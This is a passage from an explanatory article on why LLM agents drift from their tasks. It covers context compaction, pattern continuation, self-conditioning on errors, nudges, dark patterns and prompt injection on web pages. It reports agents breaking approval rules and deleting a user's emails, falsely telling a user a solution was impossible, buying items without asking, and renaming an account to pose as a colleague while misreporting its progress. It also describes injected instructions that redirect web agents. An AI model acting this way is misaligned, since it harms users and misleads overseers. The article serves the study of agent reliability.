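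Three models judged whether 81 of the summaries had kept the rule. The agent never broke the rule in the 18 cases where a majority judged that the summary had kept it, but broke it in 40 percent of the other 63. Chen also wrote a summary for GLM-5.1 that left the rule out, and the model broke the rule in 60 percent of runs. Adding the rule to the same summary reduced this to zero. GLM-5.1 also followed the rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens, so the length of the record was not the problem.

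Rule violations depended more on the summary than on the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. Each rate comes from only 15 runs, but the difference is large. The violation rate also rose from 7 to 28 percent as Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15.

Compaction mostly affected company rules that a model could not have guessed, such as a ban on purchases above 100 dollars. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety rules, such as not deleting a live database. Models learn the general rules in training, so they can follow them even when the summary omits them.

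Yue gave the rule about waiting for approval in an ordinary message, which made it vulnerable to compaction. In a comparison of three models, Chen found that compaction raised violations by 50 points when a rule arrived as a user's instruction, but not when it was in the system message, which the software left intact. This makes Yue's explanation of the deleted emails plausible, but the cause is still uncertain. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, another user suggested that the agent had been following a different instruction to be proactive. Yue replied that they had deleted all such instructions they could find beforehand, but might have missed one. The summary the agent worked from would probably settle the question.

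### A summary that changes the story

Compaction can also change an agent's direction when no explicit rule is involved. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) examines a real session in which a coding agent, running on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, had to find out why text copied from a terminal contained stray spaces and line breaks. The agent worked out that it could intercept the program's copy function and clean the text there, but the software compacted its context before it had written any of the code. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the better solution was impossible.

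Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before compaction. The agent kept to its original solution in all 15 runs with compaction switched off, but in only 13 of 35 with the software's usual summary. Twenty-six of those 35 summaries stated flatly that the solution could not work, although the agent had concluded the opposite. The agent had recorded its decision only in its private reasoning, which the summariser did not receive.

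Some agents then mistook the summary's claim for their own finding. One wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no way in. This resembles what psychologists call source confusion, in which people remember a claim but not where it came from. The false claim was probably only part of the cause, because several Qwen runs overcame a very negative summary. But with the newer GPT-6.1 Terra, every summary described the work as a finished investigation that had found no solution, and none of the 20 runs returned to the original task.

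In the simplest cases, compaction resembles losing a note. A person who writes down an instruction, forgets it and then loses the paper isn't being inattentive when they fail to carry it out. But people usually remember that there was a note and can ask about it. In all 35 Qwen runs with the usual summary, the agent showed no sign of knowing that it had already chosen a solution. It was more like a worker who takes over from a colleague and receives a handover sheet that is confidently written but wrong.

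### Keeping only the plan

If an agent drifts because it has lost an instruction, the obvious remedy is to restore the instruction. In Chen's experiments, software that reinserted the rule after every compaction brought violations back to zero and used about 47 tokens. A plan is harder to restore this way because it refers to things the agent has seen and done during the episode.

*Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) tested this in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation where an agent might have to find an object, heat it and put it somewhere. The agent ran on Llama-3.1-70B and wrote a plan near the start. In the compressed versions, the software kept the system prompt and the four latest messages and deleted the rest. The table covers 150 runs of each version.

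| What the agent could read | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7 |
| Recent messages only | 22.0 |
| Recent messages and the original plan | 20.7 |
| Recent messages and occasional reminders of the plan | 24.7 |

The plan made almost no difference. The agent had probably also lost track of where it had looked and what it had found, and a plan to heat an apple doesn't help much if the agent doesn't know where the apple is. Mehta and Datta no longer have the results for individual tasks, so they can't calculate how uncertain these percentages are, but the gap of more than 30 points between the full history and all three compressed versions is too big to ignore.

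In a separate experiment, Mehta and Datta tested how long a plan continues to affect the model's internal state. They gave the model the same history with and without the exchange that contained the plan, and compared the resulting vectors. Their measure, one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, is zero when both point in the same direction. It averaged 0.453 just before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second.

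This does not mean the model forgot its plan after one action. Both histories included the actions the plan had led to, so the plan could still influence the model through them. In a small test with Qwen3, the difference grew over time. In another test, Mehta and Datta repeatedly reinserted the plan into an agent's context, and the agent solved at most one more task out of 30. If the Llama agents had been forgetting the plan, these reminders should have helped more.

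### Notes, archives and trained pruning

Several newer systems keep the old record in storage and change what the model reads at each step. Woolford and Suzuki built one that keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word. It shortens each action to one line and removes the results and private reasoning, which the agent can recover with a search tool. The Qwen agent kept to its original solution in 24 of 35 runs with this system, compared with 13 with the usual summary. Terra did so in 14 of 20, compared with none with the usual summary, even though its search tool could not reach the earlier reasoning. The evidence comes from a single session that Woolford and Suzuki chose because compaction had gone wrong in it, and they designed the better-performing system themselves. But they registered their predictions in advance, and the models that scored the results were not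 told which system had produced each one.

The Qwen agents with this system made 37 searches, mostly for the exact output of earlier commands. Only eight were for earlier decisions. Six of these recovered the original plan, and the agent followed it in five of those six runs. In another set of runs, the researchers removed the text explaining what the agent had lost and how to treat the remaining record. The agents again made 37 searches, but none were for an earlier decision.

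Other systems give the agent more control over its context or train a second model to manage it:

- CORAL, from Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, lets an agent write down its progress and the facts it has verified, then clear everything else when it judges the context too cluttered.
- VISTA, from Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, shows the agent the size and age of each block of text and how much space is left. The agent can move blocks into an archive and read them again later.
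- ActiveContext, from Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Context Bottleneck*, uses a small model to rewrite the working record after each step. The developers trained it by rewarding it when the main model completed the task.
- CarryOn, from Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CarryOn*, combines a short list of finished and remaining work with original pieces of evidence. A small model, trained on which evidence successful agents used later, picks the pieces for each step.

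| System | Test | Model | Ordinary agent (%) | With the system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | GAIA, research questions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| VISTA | LOCA-Bench, long office-style tasks | Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7 | 50.7 |
| ActiveContext | WebArena, tasks on websites | Gemini 3 Flash | 36.4 | 41.2 |
| ActiveContext | DeepSearch, web research | Gemini 3 Flash | 53.9 | 57.1 |
| CarryOn | Average of three tests | Average of three models | 62.4 | 75.7 |

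Some of these gains are small. The WebArena percentages correspond to 60 and 68 tasks out of 165. On DeepSearch, ActiveContext's more impressive result was reducing the text from 46,700 tokens to 6,600 without lowering the success rate. VISTA's gain is much bigger, from 17 tasks out of 75 to 38, though Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code solved 32 of the same tasks without VISTA.

CORAL's developers compare it to cognitive offloading, the human habit of writing things down to free the mind for the next step. Giving CORAL's tools to a small Qwen model without further training raised its GAIA score only from 19.4 to 20.4 percent. After training on examples from Claude Sonnet 4, the model reached 41.6 percent, but it also learned how to search the web from those examples, so better note-taking may account for only part of the improvement.

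Selecting the wrong parts of the history can be worse than keeping all of it. On AppWorld, one of the three tests of CarryOn, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 43.5 percent of tasks with its full history, 79.8 percent with CarryOn, and only 11.9 percent with a simpler system that retrieved pieces of the history. All these scores measure finished tasks, so an agent that cleared an inbox efficiently could do well even if it had lost the instruction to ask first. A rule like Yue's therefore still needs separate protection.

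## Repeating the pattern of earlier steps instead of checking the task

An agent told to put a book on a desk has picked up the book and gone to a shelf. Putting the book on the shelf would be pattern continuation, because that step follows naturally from the earlier ones but doesn't fit the task. The trading agents that drifted had messages urging them towards a rival goal, but this agent has received no such messages.

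Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that wrote *Lost in the Middle*, give this example in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. They removed the task to see how far an agent would go with only the record of earlier steps.

### A task that reads "xxxx"

Liu and colleagues collected 400 situations from partway through tasks in three simulated environments: the ALFWorld household, a school science laboratory called ScienceWorld, and an online shop called WebShop. They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left the earlier actions, the current observation and the available actions unchanged. They told each model in the prompt that it could either act or ask the user a question. The table gives the percentage of responses in which the model acted. In the rest, it asked for the task or produced unusable output.

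| Model | ALFWorld (%) | ScienceWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |

Models acted more often when the next step was easier to predict from the record. In ALFWorld, an agent that has picked up a phone and arrived at a closed safe will probably open the safe, whereas an agent that has only picked up the phone could go anywhere. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7 percent of its responses in the first kind of situation and 28.9 percent in the second. In ScienceWorld the figures were 60 and 2 percent. The difference was small in WebShop, where GPT-5.6 Sol acted 89 percent of the time even when it still had to choose a colour or size without knowing what the customer wanted.

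Some of these actions are defensible. The earlier steps came from runs with a real task, so they contain clues about the task, and opening a safe does little harm if the guess is wrong. Buying something is harder to defend when the agent could easily ask first. In one WebShop case, the previous action had selected grey curtains. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the user's goal was not stated, assumed the user wanted grey ("otherwise why click it?"), and bought them.

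DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also carried on after detecting the problem, having written that the task was missing or unclear in more than 90 percent of the responses where it acted. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely wrote this, but its visible analysis was typically only about 100 characters long, so the omission is weak evidence that it did not detect the problem.

Real users are more likely to give an incomplete task than a meaningless one, so Liu and colleagues also ran whole episodes with damaged instructions and gave the agent the full task if it asked a relevant question. For example, one ScienceWorld instruction said to use the red box for one result and the green box for another, but the damaged version said "the box" both times. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 84 percent of ScienceWorld episodes with the full task and 52 percent with the damaged one. In 59 of the 62 episodes that it failed only because of the damage,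 it had asked nothing. In ALFWorld, where a damaged instruction might be "kettle shelf", its success rate fell by less than 5 percentage points. The agent could usually work out what such an instruction meant, so asking would have helped little.

### What a model learns from examples

Developers often teach a model to act as an agent by fine-tuning it on recorded examples, which adjusts its weights to make the recorded responses more likely. Suppose that in one example the agent selects a colour and a size, then buys the item. A model can learn to predict the purchase by comparing the selections with the task, or it can learn that buying usually comes after the last selection. Both methods predict the recorded action, so the training doesn't favour the one that checks the task.

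Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and measured attention weights at several points during training. The average weight on each token of the task description fell overall, while the weight on the current observation rose. This alone doesn't show that the models relied less on the task description, since later tokens can carry information that earlier layers gathered from it.

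A second test measured what the models did when the researchers kept the record the same but replaced the task with one for which the original next action was wrong. If the agent had selected blue, for instance, the new task asked for red. During training, the share of ALFWorld responses in which Qwen3-8B repeated the original action rose from 0.6 to 14.3 percent. For Ministral-8B, the rate rose from 6 to 55 percent. The rate rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment.

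Part of the increase could come from the model learning the required format, since unusable responses counted as not repeating the action. But Qwen3-8B's rate was only 3.5 percent after 20 training updates and kept rising until the 800th, when the format should no longer have been much of an obstacle. Reinforcement learning, which rewards results instead of training the model to copy examples, also made a small Qwen model more likely to repeat the wrong action.

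Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples that each began by restating the task, but the model still became more likely to repeat unsuitable actions. In one case, the agent was holding a phone beside a drawer and could have gone to the safe. It correctly wrote that the task was to put two phones in the safe, but then put the phone in the drawer.

This looks a lot like goal neglect, but the model's restatement of the task is weaker evidence of understanding than a person's would be. Every training example opened with a restatement, so the model could have learned to copy the task as a standard opening and then choose the action by continuing the pattern of earlier steps.

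### A penalty for ignoring the task

If ordinary training doesn't reward checking the task, developers can add a term that does. Liu and colleagues measure how unexpected a recorded response is by its negative log-likelihood, the average of minus the logarithm of each token's probability. They calculate this once with the original task and once with a similar but different one, keeping the rest of the context the same, and take the ratio:

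ρ = *L*(different task) / *L*(original task)

A ratio well above 1 means that the response depends on the task, because the model finds it much less likely when the task changes. If ρ₀ is the ratio before fine-tuning, the added penalty is

0.3 × max(0, ln ρ₀ − ln ρ)

For example, suppose *L* is 3.0 with the different task and 2.0 with the original before training, a ratio of 1.5. Later, these values fall to 0.6 and 0.5. The model now predicts the response better, but the ratio has dropped to 1.2, so the penalty is 0.3 × (ln 1.5 − ln 1.2), or about 0.07. If the ratio stays at 1.5 or rises, there is no penalty.

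On types of task not used in training, the penalty raised Qwen3-8B's average success rate from 42.5 to 47.6 percent. The larger Qwen3-14B gained about as much, and a Llama model gained 3 points. These are averages over three training runs, which varied by several points in some environments, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Models trained with the penalty also put more attention weight on the task and repeated fewer unsuitable actions.

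The different task has to be similar to the original. When the researchers picked it at random, success rates stayed close to those of ordinary fine-tuning. A response about heating an apple is already very unlikely if the task is to find a book, so the model learns little from that comparison.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent's record can also contain wrong actions, and an agent that continues the pattern may keep making errors. Even without this effect, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has only an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked whether the error rate at each step also rises as the record gets longer.

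The task needed no planning. A model received a list of common words, each with a number. On each turn it was given one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But by the 15th turn, even Qwen3-32B, working without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

A wrong total makes every later total wrong, so Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total. Accuracy on this measure still fell over the run. To find out why, they rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and tested it at turn 100. The more errors the earlier answers contained, the less accurate the model was. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Hu and Lewis found the same effect when they planted 1-back answers in a 2-back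 task, although their planted answers followed the wrong rule instead of containing arithmetic errors.

Errors in the record also lowered the accuracy of larger models, although the length of the record hardly affected them. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. The effect of errors fits the idea that models learn in training to predict the likely continuation of a text, since a text full of wrong sums will probably contain another one.

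Written reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models trained to reason. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The software also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning did not refer back to their old answers, which could also explain the result. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking it to check its earlier work gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up the context window and contained mistakes.

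*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier wrong answers can also mislead newer commercial models on problems they otherwise answer confidently. Part of the evidence is the correlation between a model's usual accuracy on a problem and its accuracy after two wrong answers of its own. This correlation was only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, but 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the latter two, the problems that were easy without the wrong answers mostly stayed the easier ones, though the correlations don't show how far accuracy fell.

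Self-conditioning is harder to measure in ordinary agent work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs and judged that something similar had happened in about 48 percent of the failures in ALFWorld, 33 percent in WebShop and 20 percent on GAIA's research questions. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, but an agent can also do that because it doesn't know a better method.

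### Trying the same failed action again

An agent sometimes repeats an action immediately after reading that it failed. Gumaan (2026) measured this in *Feedback That Backfires*, using six very small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In one experiment, a model sent a faulty command to a software tool and received an error message. The probability of that command, among four possible next commands, rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

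To test whether the models had misunderstood the error message, Gumaan replaced it with an acknowledgement that didn't say if the command had worked. Most of the increase remained, and Gumaan attributes 83 percent of it to the wording of the failed command in the record. This resembles how models copy single words in factual prompts, but here a whole command becomes more likely. Telling the models not to repeat the command didn't help, perhaps because the command was still there to copy.

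Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common. The deletion restored the context that had produced the mistake, and a model that always picks its most likely next token will produce the same output from the same context. Replacing the command with a description of what had gone wrong worked better, removing 76 percent of the increase. These models are far smaller than those that run most commercial agents, so the percentages may not carry over, but the problem with restoring an identical context doesn't depend on a model's size.

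### The counter that lost count

To keep the running total in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, a model had to look up a number and add it. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) included an easier task, a counter that goes up by one at each step. Qwen3-8B processed 400 records per run. For each record, it had to write the count so far, copy a code in capital letters, add two numbers, and copy a random token. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

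The counter made no errors in 20 full runs, a total of 8,000 steps, and none in a repeat on a second machine. Serval then put a block of irrelevant office text and made-up codes before each record. The counter failed at some point in all 20 runs on both machines, and more than 60 percent of the counts were wrong.

Serval suggests that the block may have disrupted the regular layout of the prompt, which the model had been using to continue the count. Length is an unlikely explanation, because the software removed each block after its step, and at step 100 the input was only about 14 percent longer than without the blocks. The model was also still reading the records properly, since there was no clear change in how often it got the codes and sums wrong.

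A second experiment shows that the counter depended on the counts the model had already written. At about step 100, Serval added 10 to one of these counts and let the model continue. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with a short reminder of the true count, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs.

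Continuing a count from the wrong number is not obviously a lapse. Someone keeping a tally who sees 110 on the last line will write 111 on the next, and is unlikely to recount the lines. The model may have correctly followed the rule "add one to the last count". Its mistake was relying on the recorded count, though doing so is usually sensible.

Serval next combined the reminder with the irrelevant text, in runs of 200 steps:

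| Text before each record | Runs with a wrong count (of 20) | Wrong counts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | 15 | 37 |
| Irrelevant text and neutral filler | 19 | 43 |
| Irrelevant text and the true count | 0 | 0 |

The filler was as long as the reminder, so adding text next to the record was not enough by itself. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the fifteen runs with an error, the model never returned to the true count in five, returned and stayed there in four, and returned but went wrong again in most of the others.

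The content of a reminder matters too. When Serval repeated the rules of the task before each record, the counter failed in six of eight runs, and all eight had an error in spotting duplicates within the first 25 steps. Without added text, no run had such an error that early. A list of the codes already seen reduced errors with duplicates but made the counter fail in every run.

All the experiments with added text used one compressed 8-billion-parameter model, with its written reasoning switched off, on one artificial task in French. Reasoning removed self-conditioning on the running total, so it might protect the counter as well. Serval tested other model sizes only without added text. The counter failed in 14 of 20 runs with the 4-billion-parameter version, in none with the 14-billion version, and still in 2 with the 32-billion version. The reminders also came from an experimenter who always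 knew the true count. A real agent would need a program or some other trustworthy source to supply the count.

### Shortening the record

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that as the record grew, models gave more attention weight to their own earlier responses, while the weight on the user's messages stayed about the same. The tenth token of a new response, for instance, gave extra weight to tokens near the tenth position in earlier responses. A model that uses its old responses as a template would be expected to do this. If the record does supply the pattern, removing some of it should help.

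Wan and colleagues let the agent's record grow to 12 exchanges, cut it back to the latest one, and let it grow again. Across eight simulated environments, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 54.4 with the full record to 68.9. The biggest gain, from 39 to 83, was in a maze, where an agent that repeats itself goes round in circles. Summarising the old exchanges did no better on average than deleting them, so removing old material may account for much of a summary's benefit.

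The gain from cutting the record depends on what the agent still needs from it. In ALFWorld, doing so raised Qwen3-8B's score by about 7 points but lowered GPT-4o mini's by a similar amount. Mehta and Datta's agents did far worse in the same environment when they lost most of their history.

A clean record can also mislead an agent. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that in experiments on self-conditioning, researchers plant errors in text that isn't connected to any environment. When a real agent makes a mistake, it may damage a file or send a message. If the software deletes the mistake from the record but leaves the file damaged, the agent loses its best clue to what is wrong.

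### Comparison with action slips

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, explains slips by treating actions as sets of learned routines. An intention activates a main routine and its parts, and each part starts when conditions match its trigger. Several routines can be active at once, so a familiar situation can start the wrong one, which psychologists call a capture error. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* gives the example of someone who turns on a computer to pay bills, opens the browser, and starts answering email instead.

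The agent that puts the phone in the drawer seems to fit this description, because the situation suggests a familiar action but the task requires a different one. People also repeat steps needlessly when they think they are less far along in a task than they are, as James Reason's *The Human Contribution* describes. An agent that repeats a failed command differs in that the record shows it has just tried that command.

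A person's habit usually comes from long practice, whereas a model's can come from training or from the record of its earlier steps. The experiments separate these sources fairly well. When Liu and colleagues kept the records the same but trained the model further, it repeated more unsuitable actions, so training can create the habit. Sinha and colleagues and Serval kept the model the same and found that changing its earlier answers changed its later ones, so a record can also create a habit within minutes.

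People can also pick up a habit that quickly. In the 1940s, the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring water with jars, all solvable by the same roundabout method. Many kept using that method on later puzzles that had a much simpler solution. This resembles what happens in a model's record more than a lifelong habit does, though the roundabout method still gave Luchins's subjects the right answer.

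People often notice a slip and correct it, though collections of everyday slips can't show how often. For agents, *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) counted errors, including those that went uncorrected. It found 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, usually within two or three steps. One agent made a slip that a person could easily make, typing the departure airport into the browser's address bar instead of the form. It noticed at the next step and went back to the airline's site.

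On the desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66 percent of its errors, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 46 percent. On the web tasks, GPT-5 corrected only 33 percent, but it used different software, and the records had no screenshots, which may have hidden some corrections. These figures cover every kind of error, including misunderstandings, not just slips.

An earlier mistake doesn't always make the next one worse. After correcting one error, an agent corrected a later error of the same type 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for a later error of a different type. The agent may have reused its first correction, in which case continuing the pattern helped. Or some types of error may be easy to correct every time.

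When agents fail, they often have the evidence they need. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a Claude model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs that agents rescued by noticing such evidence.

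Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, although its record contained two observations that showed the mistake.

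## Distractions in the web pages and screens an agent works with

The agent that renamed its own chat account caused its own trouble. An agent that works on websites also meets material that other people put there for their own reasons. This material can affect it in four ways:

- Unrelated content, such as an extra product in a list, merely stands on the page.
- A nudge presents the options so that one of them becomes easier or more tempting to choose.
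- A pop-up covers the page and asks for a click.
- A false instruction tells the agent what to do, although its writer has no right to.

An irrelevant sentence in a word problem is static and can at worst cause a wrong answer, whereas an agent distracted on a website can take an action, such as buying something.

### Simulated screens

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Caution for the Environment*, built 1,198 simulated screens containing harmless but irrelevant content that could distract a model from the user's goal. Some were pages of search results with one fake result, others were lists of recommended products with one invented product, and the rest showed a pop-up or a chat window. Each model received a goal and a screenshot and chose one action. The researchers classified the action as correct, distracted, or invalid (matching nothing available on the screen).

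Content that was merely present on the page did little harm to the strongest models of 2024. GPT-4o clicked the fake search result on 2.4 percent of screens and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 3.6 percent. They chose the invented product more often, on 8 and 22 percent of screens respectively. These rates count clicks on the added item, not how much accuracy fell compared with the same page without it. A low rate also doesn't show that a model is capable. SeeClick, a small model specialised for screens, had the lowest average rate of distracted actions, at 6.8 percent, but nearly half of its actions were invalid.

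Ma and colleagues tested whether the models clicked the wrong thing because they had trouble reading the screen. They made the reading easier in two ways. In one version, the model listed the actions it could see before choosing one. In the other, the researchers supplied the list as text. The table shows how often each model followed the pop-up instead of dismissing it.

| Model | Screenshot only (%) | Model lists the actions first (%) | Researchers supply the list (%) |
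|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 16.1 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4v | 6.6 | 12.5 | 16.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9 | 17.0 | 21.7 |
| Qwen-VL-plus | 27.1 | 76.9 | 77.5 |
| GLM-4v | 59.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Making the screen easier to read by providing a text list mostly made the agents more distracted. Qwen-VL-plus's increase is partly misleading, because 69 percent of its actions were invalid when it had only the screenshot. Among its valid actions, the distracted share rose from 79 to 90 percent. GPT-4o made few invalid actions with only the screenshot, and the distracted share of its valid actions rose from 7 to 26 percent. A text list may present the pop-up's button in the same way as all the others and remove the visual signs that it belongs to an advert.

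So GPT-4o probably misjudged which actions were relevant to the task. Some of the clicks may not have been mistakes, though, because the user's goal on these screens was to browse a shop's website, and a person who is browsing might reasonably accept a coupon.

An agent also has to use what it learned on earlier screens. An early test of this was OEDD, a 2024 collection of scripted agent histories. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to choose the better of two actions by combining two facts from the history. When the history was longer than 1,615 tokens and a trivial red herring followed the facts, all three models did worse than random choice. A model that had lost the facts and guessed would have been right half the time, so either the red herring led the models towards the wrong action, or using only one of the two facts made that action look better.

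### Nudges

Nudges have a much better human baseline. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, gave 14 models a game that people had played in earlier experiments. The player sees a table of hidden numbers, in which each column is a basket and each row is a type of prize with its own weight. The player can pay to uncover cells, one at a time, and then picks a basket. If *w* is the weight of a prize and *v* the number in the basket's cell for that prize, the player earns

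(*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …) − (cost per cell × cells uncovered)

For example, a player who uncovers five cells, losing 2 points for each, earns 161 points from a basket worth 171. Picking baskets at random earns about 150 points, and the best possible strategy earns about 184.

The researchers tested four nudges:

- **Default:** the game offers one basket at the start, which the player can accept or decline. It is the basket with the most prizes, ignoring their weights.
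- **Suggestion:** the game recommends a random basket, either before or after the player's first choice, and uncovers one of its high numbers for free.
- **Highlighting:** cells in one randomly chosen row cost 1 point to uncover instead of 3.
- **Optimal nudge:** the game uncovers six cells at the start, three of them chosen by a mathematical model of human search to be as useful as possible.

People chose the default basket 51 percent of the time when the game didn't offer it as the default and 88 percent when it did. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini accepted it every time it was offered. People took 35 percent of the early suggestions and 25 percent of the late ones. Many models took between 42 and 77 percent of the late ones, though o3 Mini took 7 percent. When the cheap row was not the most valuable one, people started there 57 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent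 for GPT-4o and 100 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Three stronger reasoning models (o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) did not differ reliably from people on any of these measures.

Following a nudge isn't always a mistake. The default was usually a good basket, and people's average earnings rose from 161 to 175 points when the game offered it. Nearly all the models earned 175 to 179 points with the default, including those that accepted it automatically. Starting with the cheap row is also attractive because its cells cost a third as much. The evidence that oversensitivity is harmful is strongest for suggestions. When the game made suggestions, people earned 171 to 174 points, while most models earned between 137 and 166.

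The optimal nudge tests whether players use better information when they get it. People earned 163 points when all six uncovered cells were random, 170 when three of them held extreme values, and 175 when the mathematical model chose those three. GPT-5 also improved, from 172 to 177 to 180. GPT-4o Mini earned only 130 to 138 points whatever the game uncovered, less than random choice earns, and tended to pay to uncover far too many cells.

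Prompting helped only a little. When Cherep and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, or showed them 12 examples of human play, some models searched more as people do but were still sensitive to nudges. Larger reasoning budgets worked better. GPT-5 accepted the default 99 percent of the time with minimal reasoning, but with a medium budget it did so less often than people did. However, its low budget cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal reasoning, and its medium budget more than 100 times as much. More reasoning also made Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly more likely to start with an unhelpful row.

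A model that accepts every default is still playing, but it gives one of the game's cues, the default, too much weight. None of this looks like a loss of focus. A weakness of the comparison is that the models read the table as text, while people played the original version on a screen.

### Tricks on shopping sites

Real websites use stronger methods, such as dark patterns, which are designs that mislead people into choices that benefit the site. A pre-ticked expensive extra is one example. For *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) inserted 123 dark patterns into 55 live websites and had 29 people and five agents shop there. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Of the people, 25 thought the patterns came from the sites themselves.

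People and agents both avoided preselected extras, confusingly worded buttons and hidden information less than half the time. They avoided several blunter tricks more than 85 percent of the time, such as text meant to make the shopper feel guilty, invented claims of popularity, and false demands to download an app. Guo and colleagues place pop-up adverts in neither group.

The definition of falling for a pattern explains much of this result. A shopper falls for a pop-up by clicking on the advert, for a preselected extra by leaving it ticked, and for hidden information by never opening the text about an additional fee. The last two are among the three most successful patterns, and both succeed when the shopper does nothing. In these cases the agent stays on its task but fails to deal with something that was on the page all along.

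The similarity between people and agents may be smaller on other tasks or with other people. The participants had a median age of 25, and all shopped online at least once a week. They knew the shopping was simulated, so an unwanted $99 protection plan probably worried them less than it would have in a real purchase.

### Text that poses as an instruction

A web page can also contain text written to look like an instruction to the agent. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which such text took control of web agents.

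The chat screens that Ma and colleagues built are a milder case, because nobody in them is trying to attack the agent. The user wants one thing done in a chat program, while the conversation on the screen contains instructions for doing another. Given only the screenshot, GPT-4o followed the conversation's instructions on 19 percent of screens and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 percent. When the available actions were supplied as text, the rates rose to 30 and 38 percent. Developers have since trained models to resist such text, so these rates are a poor guide to agents in late 2026.

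An agent that obeys such a message has read it, understood it and carried it out correctly, and may even have concentrated on it better than on anything else on the page. Its mistake is to treat a stranger's words as if they had the user's authority. The closest human counterpart is an employee who pays a false invoice after an email that seems to come from the boss. Checking who sent the email would help the employee avoid this mistake, but concentrating harder would not.

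The user's request and the stranger's message both reach the model as tokens, so Ma and colleagues tried to make them easier to tell apart. They trained a small Llama model to respond to whatever text followed a special marker, then put the marker before the user's goal. On the chat screens, distracted actions fell from 61.8 to 53.6 percent, a difference of only 9 screens out of 110, so the gain could be partly luck. The training made almost no difference on the pop-up screens, where the problem is less about who is giving orders. Describing the marker in the prompt without training the model made the chat results worse.

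An agent needs to follow some of the instructions on a page, such as those to enter a date in a certain format or press "Continue" after choosing a seat. These instructions help with the user's task. A safe agent therefore has to check whether each instruction serves the goal it already has, as well as who wrote it.

### What draws a click

Movement can capture a person's eyes, but an agent that works from screenshots receives only still images. Colour and size might still attract it.

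Yu and colleagues tested this on saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR. They changed the appearance of the first item on each page without changing its text, and let four agents scroll and click on the item they preferred. Each agent saw each version 50 times. A coloured background increased how often the agents chose the item by about 12 percentage points on average. Enlarging the item's card from 0.8 to 1.5 times the normal size raised the rate by about 20 points. Position also had a strong effect, with OpenAI's agent choosing the item 36 percent of the time in its original place and 5.5 percent in a sidebar.

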